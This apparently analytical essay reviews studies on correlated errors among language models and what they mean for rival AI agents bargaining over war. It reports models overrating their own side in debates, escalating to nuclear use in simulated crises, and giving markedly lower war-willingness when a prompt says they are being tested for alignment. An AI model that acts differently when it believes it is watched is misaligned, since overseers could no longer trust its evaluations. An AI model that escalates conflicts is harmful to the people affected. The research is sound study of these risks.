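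The random rates of 13% and 33% also don't account for some wrong options being more tempting than others. If the three wrong options on a question attract 60%, 30% and 10% of the people who get it wrong, two unrelated people who get it wrong will choose the same option 46% of the time. The estimate gap is the same whatever causes a shared mistake, but this kind of agreement is poor evidence that the models' training caused it, because human experts with different teachers might choose the same option.

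Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the errors of 38 models, including 2026 models such as GPT-5.6, on ten sets of test questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each wrong answer attracts models in general, then measured how much more the pair agreed on wrong answers than this predicted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess agreement was about 0.14 both for pairs whose everyday answers were closest in meaning and for pairs whose everyday answers were furthest apart.

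This correction can remove too much or too little. If all 38 models have learned the same falsehood, it counts as a tempting option, so the correction removes it even though it is the kind of error that rivals would share. But the expected figure uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for all the models still raise the excess.

Tieman and Markou also found that pairs of models tended to fail together more when their replies shared more patterns of wording. They measured this overlap by compressing pairs of replies to open-ended prompts, much as a computer compresses a file, and removing the part due to how often each character occurred. The pairs with the most in common had an excess of 0.167, and the pairs with the least had 0.086, so models that word their advice differently can still be wrong about the same things. The excess showed no such trend with similarity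 in meaning.

The multiple-choice format can also produce patterns in errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as they would if the questions required the same missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern followed the letters when Ali rotated the options, and it depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Leaderboards that include many weak models therefore call for caution, because models may favour certain letters when they guess. Stronger models guess less often, so letter preference is unlikely to explain why they agree more.

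### Forecasts that correlate and still differ

Estimating a rival's chance of winning is more like forecasting than taking an exam. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the online forecasting site Metaculus, all settled between 2019 and 2025. Each model saw the question's title and background and returned one probability. The error was that probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

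Some models may have seen the outcomes in training. Spiro therefore excluded the 27% of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right, and the average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. He compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the three models behave like a "single oracle with noise".

Spiro measures errors against yes-or-no outcomes, which by itself raises the correlation between them. Suppose every event has a true chance of 50%, and two forecasters each miss that figure by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 15 points. Both forecasts will be about 50 points too low when an event happens and about 50 points too high when it doesn't. Their errors against the outcomes therefore correlate at 0.92, although their misjudgements of the true chance are unrelated. The comparison with human forecasters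 is fair only if the human errors were also measured against yes-or-no outcomes.

Spiro's data allow a rough limit on this effect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The Metaculus community scored 0.084. Even a forecaster who knew the true chances would score above zero, because outcomes are partly luck, but a forecaster who used the community's information perfectly would score at least as well as the community did. Luck can therefore account for at most 0.084 of the covariance between two models' errors. For GPT-4o and Claude, the covariance is about 0.133. Subtracting the full 0.084 from the covariance and from each model's variance still leaves a correlation of about 0.63.

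This limit assumes that the models had no information about the outcomes that the community lacked. The models saw only the title and background, while the forecasters could follow the news, so part of the shared error that remains comes from ignorance rather than misjudgement. Agents that can search for recent reports would probably share less of that ignorance.

The same figures show how far apart the models' forecasts were. A Brier score equals the variance of the errors plus the square of the average error. GPT-4o scored 0.183 and its forecasts were 0.118 too high on average, so the variance of its errors was 0.183 − 0.118² = 0.169, a standard deviation of 0.41. Claude scored 0.161 with an average error of 0.071, which gives a variance of 0.156 and a standard deviation of 0.39. With a correlation of 0.822, the variance of the difference between their errors is:

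0.169 + 0.156 − 2 × 0.822 × 0.411 × 0.395 = 0.058

Both models' errors are measured from the same outcome, so subtracting one error from the other leaves the difference between the two forecasts. For GPT-4o and Claude, that difference had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, even though their errors correlated at 0.82.

| Pair | Error correlation | Correlation after removing the most that luck could add | Standard deviation of the difference between forecasts |
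|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 | 0.63 | 24 points |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 | 0.49 | 29 points |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 | 0.45 | 29 points |

Spiro set aside the 27% of questions on which all three forecasts were within five points of one another. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from the remaining questions, where GPT-4o and Claude differed by about 28 points.

If one rival relied on GPT-4o and the other on Claude to estimate A's chance, and the estimates differed as these forecasts did, they would be too far apart for a deal about 20% of the time when the combined costs of fighting are 0.20. This assumes the differences are normally distributed. The figure was 17% for the two uncorrelated agents in the earlier table, whose errors had a standard deviation of 15 points, so here rivals using the more correlated pair would be more likely to fight. The gap between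 estimates depends on the size of the errors as well as their correlation.

Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured each model's error as its rating minus a human's. The errors of two models from different companies correlated at about 0.65 on average. Some of that correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because if the human rated a résumé too harshly, every model would appear to overrate it.

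### Two runs of one model

Two runs of the same model can give different answers, so agents that share a base model don't necessarily make identical errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.51 million answers to their 529 estimation questions from 15 freely downloadable models. They expressed each error in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two runs of the same model and at 0.59 between two different models. The correct answers are numbers, so the luck of yes-or-no outcomes doesn't affect these correlations.

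If all the errors have the same standard deviation *s*, the formula for the estimate gap and these correlations imply that two runs of one model would typically differ by about 0.43*s*, two different models by about 0.90*s*, and two unrelated estimators by 1.41*s*. Using two different models instead of one therefore roughly doubles the gap, but their estimates are still much closer together than those of independent estimators would be. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested modest models without the long step-by-step reasoning that newer systems use, and they tested no leading commercial models.

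After subtracting each model's average error on a question, the remaining errors were unrelated between runs with the same instructions. Some models were run with two versions of the instructions, and runs with the same version shared a small additional error. In six models, this shared error accounted for up to 11% of the variation in errors. Rivals write their own instructions for their agents, so agreement between those agents should be somewhat below 0.91 even before either side adds private files.

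All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. A typical model switched from over- to underestimating at around two million, and its estimates rose only about fourfold when the true quantity rose tenfold. If two agents lacked reliable figures and had to guess the sizes of two armies this way, both would underestimate how lopsided the contest was. This kind of shared error can widen the gap between rivals.

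### Where shared errors come from

Shared weights (a model's numerical parameters) are the most direct cause. The Llama pair on HELM suggests that models that start with the same weights can stay very similar after further training, but it is only one pair. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compares model families more broadly, using 17 models that answer questions about images. It reports that right and wrong answers correlated at 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families.

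Fortuna and Bertalanič found almost no such difference. Their models' average errors correlated at 0.833 within a family and 0.825 between families, a gap that could easily be chance. Models of the same generation were slightly more alike (0.871) than models of different generations (0.824). Family may matter so little because a family name covers models of different sizes, which developers often train separately, so they may share a company and a training recipe but no weights. The "same architecture" variable in Kim and colleagues' regression has the same weakness, since two developers can each train the same design from scratch. Neither study isolates the case that matters most for rivals, in which each side fine-tunes its own copy of one base model.

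Distillation might explain why pairs like text-unicorn and Palmyra are so similar, but nobody outside the two companies can tell whether it does. Two companies could also have near-identical models because of a licence or a common supplier. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, to keep a developer's distillation of its own models from distorting the trend. Their results therefore don't show how much distillation matters, and distillation between competitors could still explain some of the similarity they found.

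A more general explanation is that developers train their models on much the same public text. If models pick up people's mistakes from that text, their errors should follow the same pattern as human errors. To test this, Spiro sorted the Metaculus questions into five subjects and calculated how far the three models, and the human forecasters, overestimated the chance of a yes in each. For questions settled before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the two patterns correlated at 0.87. On technology, for example, the models and the forecasters were both about 25 points too high. Since few people had language models to consult before then, Spiro argues that the models inherited the bias from people.

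This evidence is thin. It rests on five data points, and the probability of so high a correlation arising by chance was 0.053, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Technology has only 16 questions from that period, and without it the correlation drops to about 0.55. Because outcomes are yes-or-no, if unusually few of those 16 events happened, the models and the forecasters would both look too optimistic about technology, even if neither had learned from the other. For questions settled after ChatGPT's release the correlation was −0.28, but there were few of them, and by Spiro's own test the change could easily be chance. It is plausible that models inherit human errors, but questions with known true probabilities would provide better evidence.

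Most language models use a design called the transformer. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that switching to an alternative such as Mamba, which processes text differently, may not be enough to make models' errors more diverse. Some models are exceptions to the general similarity. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), a test of everyday calculations, the answer patterns of Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated at only about 0.38 to 0.54 with those of most of the other models tested.

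Both large studies of exam questions, by Goel and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, found that more capable models make more similar errors. This may be because improvement removes the errors that models don't share. Weak models make many careless mistakes that other weak models don't make. As models improve, these disappear, leaving errors on questions that mislead every model and on questions with wrong answer keys. Goel and colleagues tested a simple version of this explanation and found models only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend. Neither study shows that greater capability makes models converge, since neither could change a model's ability while keeping everything else the same.

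If better models make errors that are both smaller and more correlated, two agents built on strong models from competing developers should disagree less than two built on weak ones, which is reassuring for rivals who use them. But any remaining error is more likely to be one that both agents make, and comparing their estimates won't reveal a shared error.

Post-training may also make models more alike. Spiro suggests that training on people's ratings could give different companies' models similar patterns of confidence. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with capability in models trained this way, which fits Spiro's suggestion but doesn't prove it. Neither study compared the same model before and after this training.

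Spiro found that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 12 points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. If both sides in a dispute asked whether A would win, they would share an error in A's favour, and most of it would cancel. But each government is more likely to ask whether its own side would win. If the lean towards yes carried over to such questions, two rivals using GPT-4o would each overrate their own chances by about 12 points. Their estimates of A's chance would then differ by about 24 points on average, more than combined costs of 0.20 could offset.

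## Do language models overrate their own side in the same way?

Spiro's forecasting questions had no opposing sides, so they could not test whether models overrate their own side. To test that, researchers have to set two models against each other and ask each to estimate its chance of winning.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had large language models (LLMs) debate each other in formal debates. On average, both sides expected to win, even when they were copies of the same model.

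### Debates in which both sides expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen had ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Qwen debate six policy motions adapted from a debating championship for schools. One motion would make the G20 countries join a single carbon market instead of running their own carbon taxes. In each debate, one model argued for the motion (the Proposition) and the other against it (the Opposition). Each gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. The two models wrote their speeches for each round at the same time, so each could read only the speeches from earlier rounds.

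After each speech, the model privately bet between 0 and 100 on winning and wrote down its reasons. Prasad and Nguyen read the bet as the model's estimate, in percent, of its own chance. Since exactly one side wins a debate, the two sides' true chances add up to 100%, so their bets should average 50 over many debates. The researchers can therefore detect overconfidence from an average above 50, without knowing who won.

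The experiment had four conditions of 60 debates each. In one, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself and was told in the prompt that its opponent was an equally competent copy. In one of these three, the models were also told that each side had exactly a 50% chance of winning. In another, the bets were public, so each side could see the other's.

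| Opponents | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates in which both sides closed above 75 | Estimate gap at opening | Estimate gap at closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Copies | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Copies, with the odds stated as 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% | 0 | 0.14 |
| Copies, with public bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% | 0.27 | 0.48 |

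The last two columns convert the bets into estimate gaps. If each side puts its own chance of winning at *q*, the gap is 2*q* − 1. For different models at the opening, that is 2 × 0.729 − 1 = 0.46. If the models were rivals in a dispute with combined costs of 0.20, the average gap would rule out a settlement in every condition except the one where the prompt stated the odds.

Both sides usually ended the debate expecting to win. Summing the categories in the paper's breakdown of closing bets puts both sides above 50 in all 60 debates between different models and in 95% of the private-bet debates between copies of the same model. When the odds were stated as 50%, both sides still finished above 50 in about 62% of debates.

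People overrate themselves in debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 paper by Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep, in which American college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65% on average. But the students' estimates varied much more, with a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the models' opening bets against different models. An overconfident student will sometimes meet one who expects to lose, and those two could make a deal. Such deals are seldom possible between models, because nearly all of them overrate themselves by a similar amount.

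Confidence also rose during the debates. Among copies with private bets, the average went from 64 after the opening speeches to 69 after the rebuttals and 75 at the end. A good argument for one side lowers the other's chance of winning, so either debater's confidence might reasonably rise or fall, but both should not keep rising. The two sides read the same arguments, yet their estimates of who would win moved further apart.

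Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to have a better than 75% chance of winning. This is true of the real chances but not quite of the estimates, because each side bets after writing a speech that its opponent hasn't read. Similarly, in Fey and Ramsay's dice game, two players who have both rolled high each have some reason to expect a win. But debaters whose bets are accurate on average couldn't both be this confident so often. If sides that bet above 75 really won more than 75% of the time, debates with one such side would have to be at least twice as common as debates with two. When both sides bet above 75, one of them loses, so their joint win rate is 50%. Even if every lone confident side won, it would take two of those debates to offset each debate with two confident sides and bring the overall win rate up to 75%. In debates between different models, 31.7% ended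 with one side above 75 and 61.7% with both, which is about a quarter of the minimum ratio.

### Why identical copies disagree

In these debates, two copies of one model had the same parameters and nearly the same instructions. Each added about 14 points too many to the chances of whichever side it was arguing for. If we measured each copy's error on its own side's chances, the errors would look alike, and we might conclude that the copies agree.

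For bargaining, we have to measure both errors on the same quantity, the chance that A wins. If the true chance is 50%, A's copy estimates 64%, while B's copy gives B 64% and therefore A 36%. The errors are 14 points in opposite directions, so the shared tendency to overrate one's own side produces a 28-point gap. If both copies had made the same error about A, there would be no gap.

The errors in these debates are also large. Copies of the same model overrated themselves by an average of 0.14 at the opening and 0.25 at the close, and different models by 0.23 and 0.33. All four averages are above 0.10. When combined costs are 0.20, overrating above that level means that a higher correlation between the agents' other errors makes a settlement less likely.

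The size of the overestimate depended heavily on the model. Copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, opened with an average bet of 77, which implies a gap of 0.53. Copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet opened at 56 and copies of DeepSeek's chat model at 55. Their gaps, about 0.13 and 0.09, were small enough to allow a deal when costs are 0.20. Copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash opened at 43, though their bets varied widely. By the closing speeches, the gap had passed 0.20 for copies of every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash. So the models mostly erred in the same direction but by very different amounts, and two rivals using the same model would both be subject to that model's degree of error.

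### How far to trust the debates

In the table, copies of the same model placed opening bets nearly nine points lower than different models did, but this doesn't show that sharing a model reduces overconfidence. The copies' prompt included a note that the opponent was exactly as competent as they were, and the different models' prompt did not. The note could explain the lower bets, and no condition had copies debate without any information about the opponent.

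An extra experiment in the paper suggests that the note matters. Prasad and Nguyen had copies debate each other with a note that falsely described the opponent as a highly skilled debater. These copies opened at 63.9, almost the same as the copies with the accurate note. Describing the opponent as capable seems to lower the bets by a similar amount, whether the description is of a twin or an expert. The effect also varied between models. DeepSeek's chat model opened 20 points lower against a copy than against other models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 22 points lower, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Google's Gemma 3 hardly changed.

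The result for stated odds is weaker than its average of exactly 50.0 suggests, because that average includes both Gemini 2.0 Flash at 36 and GPT-4o mini at 57. OpenAI's o3-mini opened and closed at exactly 50 in all 12 of its bets, which shows that it can repeat a number from its prompt, but not that it could have worked out the number itself. In a real dispute, there is normally nobody who can tell both agents the true odds.

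According to the paper's main text, the prompt for the copies that bet publicly did not include the 50% figure, but the prompt printed in the appendix does. If the appendix is right, public bets were still 63.5 with the sentence that brought private bets down to 50. Either way, making the bets public did not lower them.

A debater's bet may not reflect how likely it thinks it is to win. As the paper describes the rules, each debater had 100 tokens, a winner gained its own bet plus the opponent's, and a loser lost its bet. A debater trying to maximise its tokens should therefore bet everything when its chance of winning is above 50% and nothing when it is below. The models don't seem to have bet this way. Another model compared the bets with the debaters' private reasoning. Where that reasoning contained a number, the bet matched it in about 91% of cases when different models debated and 82%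 when copies debated with private bets. So most of the overconfidence was already in the private reasoning, rather than added as a betting tactic.

The format of the speeches may have pushed the bets up. The rebuttal template includes a part headed "Why We Prevail", and the final speech template requires models to explain why any lost points don't undermine their case. A model therefore placed its bet just after writing reasons why it would win. Prasad and Nguyen tested a prompt that told the models to consider explicitly why the opponent could win. Copies with this prompt opened at 67.0 and closed at 70.1, so their confidence rose by 3 points instead of 11. Their estimate gap was 0.34 at the opening and 0.40 at the close. The prompt slowed the rise but did not reduce the models' initial overconfidence.

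An AI agent working for a government would probably also spend much of its time writing the case for its own side, so the one-sided format may be more realistic than it looks. But a model in a debate is mostly rating the quality of text, half of which it has written, while an agent estimating military strength would have numbers of ships, reports on morale and records of past battles. This evidence might leave the agent less room to overrate its own side, or it might give the agent more to interpret in that side's favour.

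The researchers also could not establish who won. They used a jury of six AI judges, two instances each of three models, but it was unanimous in only 38% of the debates and found for the Opposition in 72%. Prasad and Nguyen therefore rely on the rule that the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, which lets them calculate a pair's average error but not each side's error. If the Opposition has an advantage, a model that argued for the Proposition and bet 64 was much further from the truth than an opponent that bet the same.

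The samples are small, with about 12 bets per model in each condition and only six motions, so the figures for single models are rough. The averages across 120 bets, however, are too far from 50 to be due to chance. The experiments ran between February and May 2025, and developers have since released several generations of newer models. Prasad and Nguyen found no link between overconfidence and a model's size, its benchmark scores or whether it was a reasoning model, so there is little reason to expect that better models will automatically be less overconfident. Still, ten models are too few to rule out a trend, and the exact percentages may not apply to current systems.

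### Confidence in one's own answers

One possible mechanism is the chat template, the format chat products use to mark which words came from the user and which came from the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense (2026) compared a model's confidence in the same answer when it was marked as the model's own and when it was marked as the user's. They tested six openly available models on three benchmarks, with three ways of measuring confidence, and found that the models were up to 26% more confident in answers marked as their own.

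Models became less overconfident when researchers presented a model's own answer as if the user had written it and then asked how likely it was to be right. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, improved by up to 26% without retraining. That was the largest improvement they found, so the typical one is smaller.

This is a bias towards an agent's own answers, not towards its own side. An agent that concluded its side would lose would presumably be too sure of that as well. So the bias does not by itself push rivals' estimates apart, but it could stop them from converging. Suppose A's agent puts A's chance of winning at 0.75, B's agent puts it at 0.45, and they honestly exchange their estimates. Each should move towards the other's estimate. If each gives too much weight to its own, they will move too little, and the remaining gap may still be wider than the costs of fighting.

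In a debate the bias can act more directly, because the model has just written an argument for its own victory, so being too confident in its own text amounts to overrating its own side. An agent that drafts its government's war plan and then estimates the plan's chance of success would be in the same position.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues trace models' overconfidence to instruction tuning, a part of post-training, and find that the chat template makes it worse. Rivals that use the same finished model share both the tuning and the template. A developer that post-trained its own copy, paying attention to calibration, might reduce the overconfidence.

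### What simulated crises measure

Several researchers have put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises, with some alarming results. Most of these results concern willingness to fight rather than estimates of strength. An agent's willingness to fight also depends on how much weight it gives to casualties and whether its developers trained it to avoid violence, so it doesn't reliably show how accurately the agent estimates its chance of winning.

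Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of different models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number to measure how far a forecast missed, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons starting at 450 and full nuclear war at 1,000. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not the numbers.

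The errors he measured are therefore errors in predicting the opponent's next move. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint, as its opponents went 43 points higher on average than it forecast, while Gemini tended to expect too much aggression, with opponents going 55 points lower. Claude's forecasts had almost no lean in either direction.

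Fearon also traces wars to mistakes about how much an opponent is willing to risk. In one game, Claude was close to a complete victory with one turn left after the current one. It had not misjudged the size of either army, but it took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won.

The prompts gave each side's military strength, so the models did not have to estimate it. One country had 1,944 warheads and a conventional strength of 85 out of 100, and the other had 347 warheads and a conventional strength of 95. These figures were a poor guide to who would win. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had 57% of the nuclear power but lost every game against the other models, because its opponents learned that it would not use its weapons. An agent in its position that calculated its chance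 of winning from the arsenals alone would have been far too optimistic.

Payne describes a mistake he calls projection, in which a model assumes its opponent reasons as it does. GPT-5.2 usually did what it had announced, and it attributed Claude's habit of exceeding its announcements to poor judgement. Payne sees that habit as a deliberate strategy. Projection should be less of a mistake between two copies of the same model, because they work in much the same way.

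Copies of the same model still escalated against each other. In the three games that models played against themselves, Gemini reached the nuclear level on the first turn, Claude on the fourth and GPT-5.2 on the sixth. Claude's game ended after seven turns, while GPT-5.2's lasted the full 40. Each model played itself only once, and the two copies had different roles, with one leader described as cautious and the other as unpredictable. The games show only that a shared model did not prevent escalation and that the pace varied greatly between models.

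In Payne's games, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The most accommodating action any model chose was to return to the starting position. An agent that never concedes may miss a settlement even when it estimates its own chances correctly and a range of acceptable deals exists. The scenarios may have discouraged concessions, since they gave both leaders strong reasons to worry about looking weak.

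Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a game in which neither side is stronger and there is no battle whose outcome the agents could misjudge. In each round, two agents choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The outcomes for an agent, from best to worst, are attacking while the other does nothing, peace, a mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. Chupilkin ran GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model 20 times each in each of four versions of the game, for 320 games in all. Both agents in a game appear to have run on the same model, since he gives the results model by model.

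In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war. The share rose to 81% with three agents and to 100% when the agents knew there would be exactly ten rounds, and fell to 43% when they could send each other public messages. Across the four versions, GPT-5 fought in 96% of its games and Sonnet in 33%, and Sonnet had no wars in the basic version. These wars come from the risk of being attacked first, so two agents can fight without disagreeing about anything.

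The basic version also shows that sharing a model only loosely links two agents' choices. Outside Sonnet's 20 peaceful games, both agents attacked in 27 games, one attacked in 25 and neither did in 8, so agents chose to attack about 66% of the time (79 of 120 choices). If each agent had attacked with that probability regardless of what the other did, we would expect about 26 games with two attackers, 27 with one and 7 with none. The agents shared an inclination to attack, but they matched each other about as often as unrelated agents with the same inclination would. This counts against the hope that copies will reliably settle on restraint together just because they are copies.

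### The same odds, different decisions

In two studies, the same researcher gave models the odds and asked for a decision. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked models to act as the leader of a country and rate their willingness to order an invasion from 0 to 100. He varied seven facts, each with two possible values. One was the probability of a quick victory, stated as either at least 70% or at most 30%. The others included domestic support, casualties and economic cost. He ran each of the 128 combinations 100 times.

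Five models received one of the scenarios, a war over a neighbouring country's alliances. Their average willingness ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A high probability of victory raised GPT-4o mini's willingness by 25 points and GPT-4o's by less than 2, but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by nearly 8. Chupilkin suspects that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result reflects a struggle with the scenario. Two rivals could therefore have identical estimates of relative strength and still make very different decisions, because their agents weigh the odds differently.

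In the bargaining model, an agent that gives little weight to casualties behaves as if its costs of fighting were low, which narrows the settlement range. Two agents built on the same model, if it has this tendency, would narrow the range from both ends.

Adding a single sentence to the prompt can also change how willing models say they are to start a war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models from 13 developers, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a full-scale war. For half of the 12,800 answers, he began the prompt with "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness was 7.3 out of 100 with that line and 20.7 without it, and every model was less willing with it. The smallest drop was about 5 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the largest was for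 Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which went from 27 to almost zero.

The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, the number of civilian victims had the largest effect on 12. This was mainly because the probability of success lost influence, while the weight on civilian victims changed little on average. All the models received the same forecasts, labelled only "low" or "high", so the experiment shows a change in how they used the odds. It doesn't show whether the sentence would also have changed their own estimates, because the models weren't asked for any.

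This result is a reason for caution about the other simulations. If a model answers differently when the prompt mentions a test, it may behave differently in a simulated crisis than in a ministry. Chupilkin notes that he tested only one unusually direct sentence and that a weaker hint might have a different effect. He also warns against taking the low scores as a sign that the models are safe for military use.

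None of these studies compares rivals that share a model with rivals that use different models in a contest where the researchers know each side's true chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen come closest. They test both kinds of pair and ask the models to estimate their chance of winning, but they prompted the two kinds differently, and nobody could say reliably who had won. Payne's games have a clear winner, but he asked the models to predict the opponent's next action, and each model played a copy of itself only once.

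A direct test would need a simulated battle that researchers could run thousands of times to calculate A's true chance of winning. Each agent would estimate that chance from one side's files, with the same instructions whether or not its opponent ran on the same model. Some agents would represent a side and others would be neutral analysts. The difference between the two groups' estimates would measure the self-favouring error, and the correlation between the neutral analysts' errors would measure how much of the remaining error the models share.

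## What can go wrong when both sides share the same mistaken estimate?

Suppose two rival agents run on the same foundation model, neither favours its own side, and they agree closely about who would win. Their agreement makes a settlement easier to reach, but both may be making the same mistake, which they cannot detect by comparing estimates.

If two rivals make the same error about their relative strength, the gap between their estimates doesn't change, so they will usually settle, but on the wrong terms. They may not settle at all if they share an error about the costs of fighting or the advantage of attacking first. A settlement requires the gap between their estimates to stay within their combined costs, so an error that both make about their own costs affects the total twice.

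### Both misjudge who would win

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100. A's true chance of winning a fight is 0.60, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, so any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than a fight. But the shared model overestimates A's chance by 0.15, so both agents put it at 0.75 and look for a deal that gives A between 65 and 85. If they settle on the midpoint, A gets 75 and B gets 25, though B could have expected 30 from a fight.

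The mistake does limited harm as long as nobody notices it. Compared with an even split of the true range, it moves 15 from B to A but destroys nothing, whereas a fight would have destroyed 20.

The danger comes if B learns the truth and A doesn't, perhaps because B has hired a better analyst. B now expects more from a fight than the 25 it has, so it demands at least 30. A would rather grant this than fight, since it expects only 65 from a fight. But A thinks B would get 15 from a fight, less than the 25 it already has, so B appears to be bluffing. If A refuses, B does better by attacking.

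The two sides are much safer if they learn the truth together. Slantchev explains why in his account of borders that don't match the balance of power. Fighting has costs, so what the two sides expect from a fight always adds up to less than the whole good, and at most one of them can prefer a fight to the existing division. The other side, knowing the odds, will concede enough to prevent a fight. In the example, A would give up between 5 and 25 of its 75, and the border would move without a war.

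A third party can also upset the settlement. A neighbour whose own analysts put A's chance at 0.60 may tell B that it gave away too much, and offer to help it get some back. A mediator who consults the same model as the two rivals would share their error and call the terms fair. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on systems of many AI agents, calls this kind of failure "monoculture collapse". Agents with the same flaw reach the same wrong conclusion, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

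Agreement between agents that share a foundation model is weak evidence that their estimates are correct. If each agent's error has a spread of 0.15 and the errors are unrelated, averaging the two estimates reduces the spread to about 0.11. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the spread only to about 0.14.

The same figures show how often the sides would settle on terms that one of them would reject if it knew the truth. Suppose again that neither side's estimate is biased in its own favour, each side's costs are 0.10, and the sides always evenly split the range they see. A's share is then the average of the two estimates, which falls outside the true range whenever it is wrong by more than 0.10.

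| Error correlation | No acceptable settlement | Settlement outside the true range | Settlement inside the true range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 29% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 40% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 2% | 47% | 51% |

Raising the correlation nearly eliminates deadlock, but it doesn't raise the share of disputes that end in a sound settlement. In nearly all the extra settlements, one side would prefer war if it knew the truth. These settlements are still better than deadlock if the truth stays hidden or both sides learn it at the same time. The problem shrinks as war becomes more destructive, because the range of settlements that both sides would actually prefer to war widens. If each side would lose 20 from war instead of 10, only about 16% of settlements at a correlation of 0.8 would fall outside that range.

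### Both underrate the costs of fighting

Suppose a fight would cost the two sides 0.20 in total, but the shared model leads each to expect half its true losses, so they act as if the total were 0.10. With the same error spread of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.8, the chance that no division satisfies both rises from about 2% to 15%. For agents with unrelated errors, it rises from 17% to 32%. The agents with correlated errors still do better, but they lose most of the protection that their similar estimates gave them.

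The agents can make this mistake by underrating the damage or by overrating the prize, because the model measures costs as a share of the disputed good's value. If each side would lose 10 billion dollars in a fight over something worth 100 billion, its costs are 0.10. If the shared foundation model leads both sides to value the prize at 200 billion, they will estimate their costs at 0.05, even though they have the damage exactly right. A new technology whose value is mostly speculative seems a likely case.

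It isn't clear whether language models overestimate or underestimate the costs of war. Chupilkin's invasion scenarios don't test this, because his prompts stated the casualties and the economic cost. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that models underestimate large quantities, which suggests that agents without good figures would underestimate the damage of a big war. But they would underestimate a large prize too. If an agent compressed both figures as much as the tested models did, it would think a prize ten times as large as the damage was only four times as large. It would then put its costs at 0.25 of the prize instead of 0.10, which would make a settlement easier.

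Underestimating the losses from fighting can't by itself cause a fight between sides that agree exactly on the odds. If both put A's chance of winning at 0.60 and each expects to lose 5, any division that gives A between 55 and 65 still suits both. But this range is narrower than it would be with accurate estimates, so a smaller obstacle, such as an advantage for the side that attacks first, can close it.

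### Both overrate the advantage of striking first

So far, A's chance of winning has been the same whoever starts the fight. Suppose instead that A wins with probability 0.55 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. Each side now compares a settlement with the fight it could start. A expects 55 − 10 = 45 from attacking, so it accepts 45 or more. B also expects 45 from attacking, so it will concede up to 55. They can still settle between 45 and 55, but that range is half as wide as it would be if striking first made no difference. Its width is the combined costs minus the advantage of striking first, here 20 − 10.

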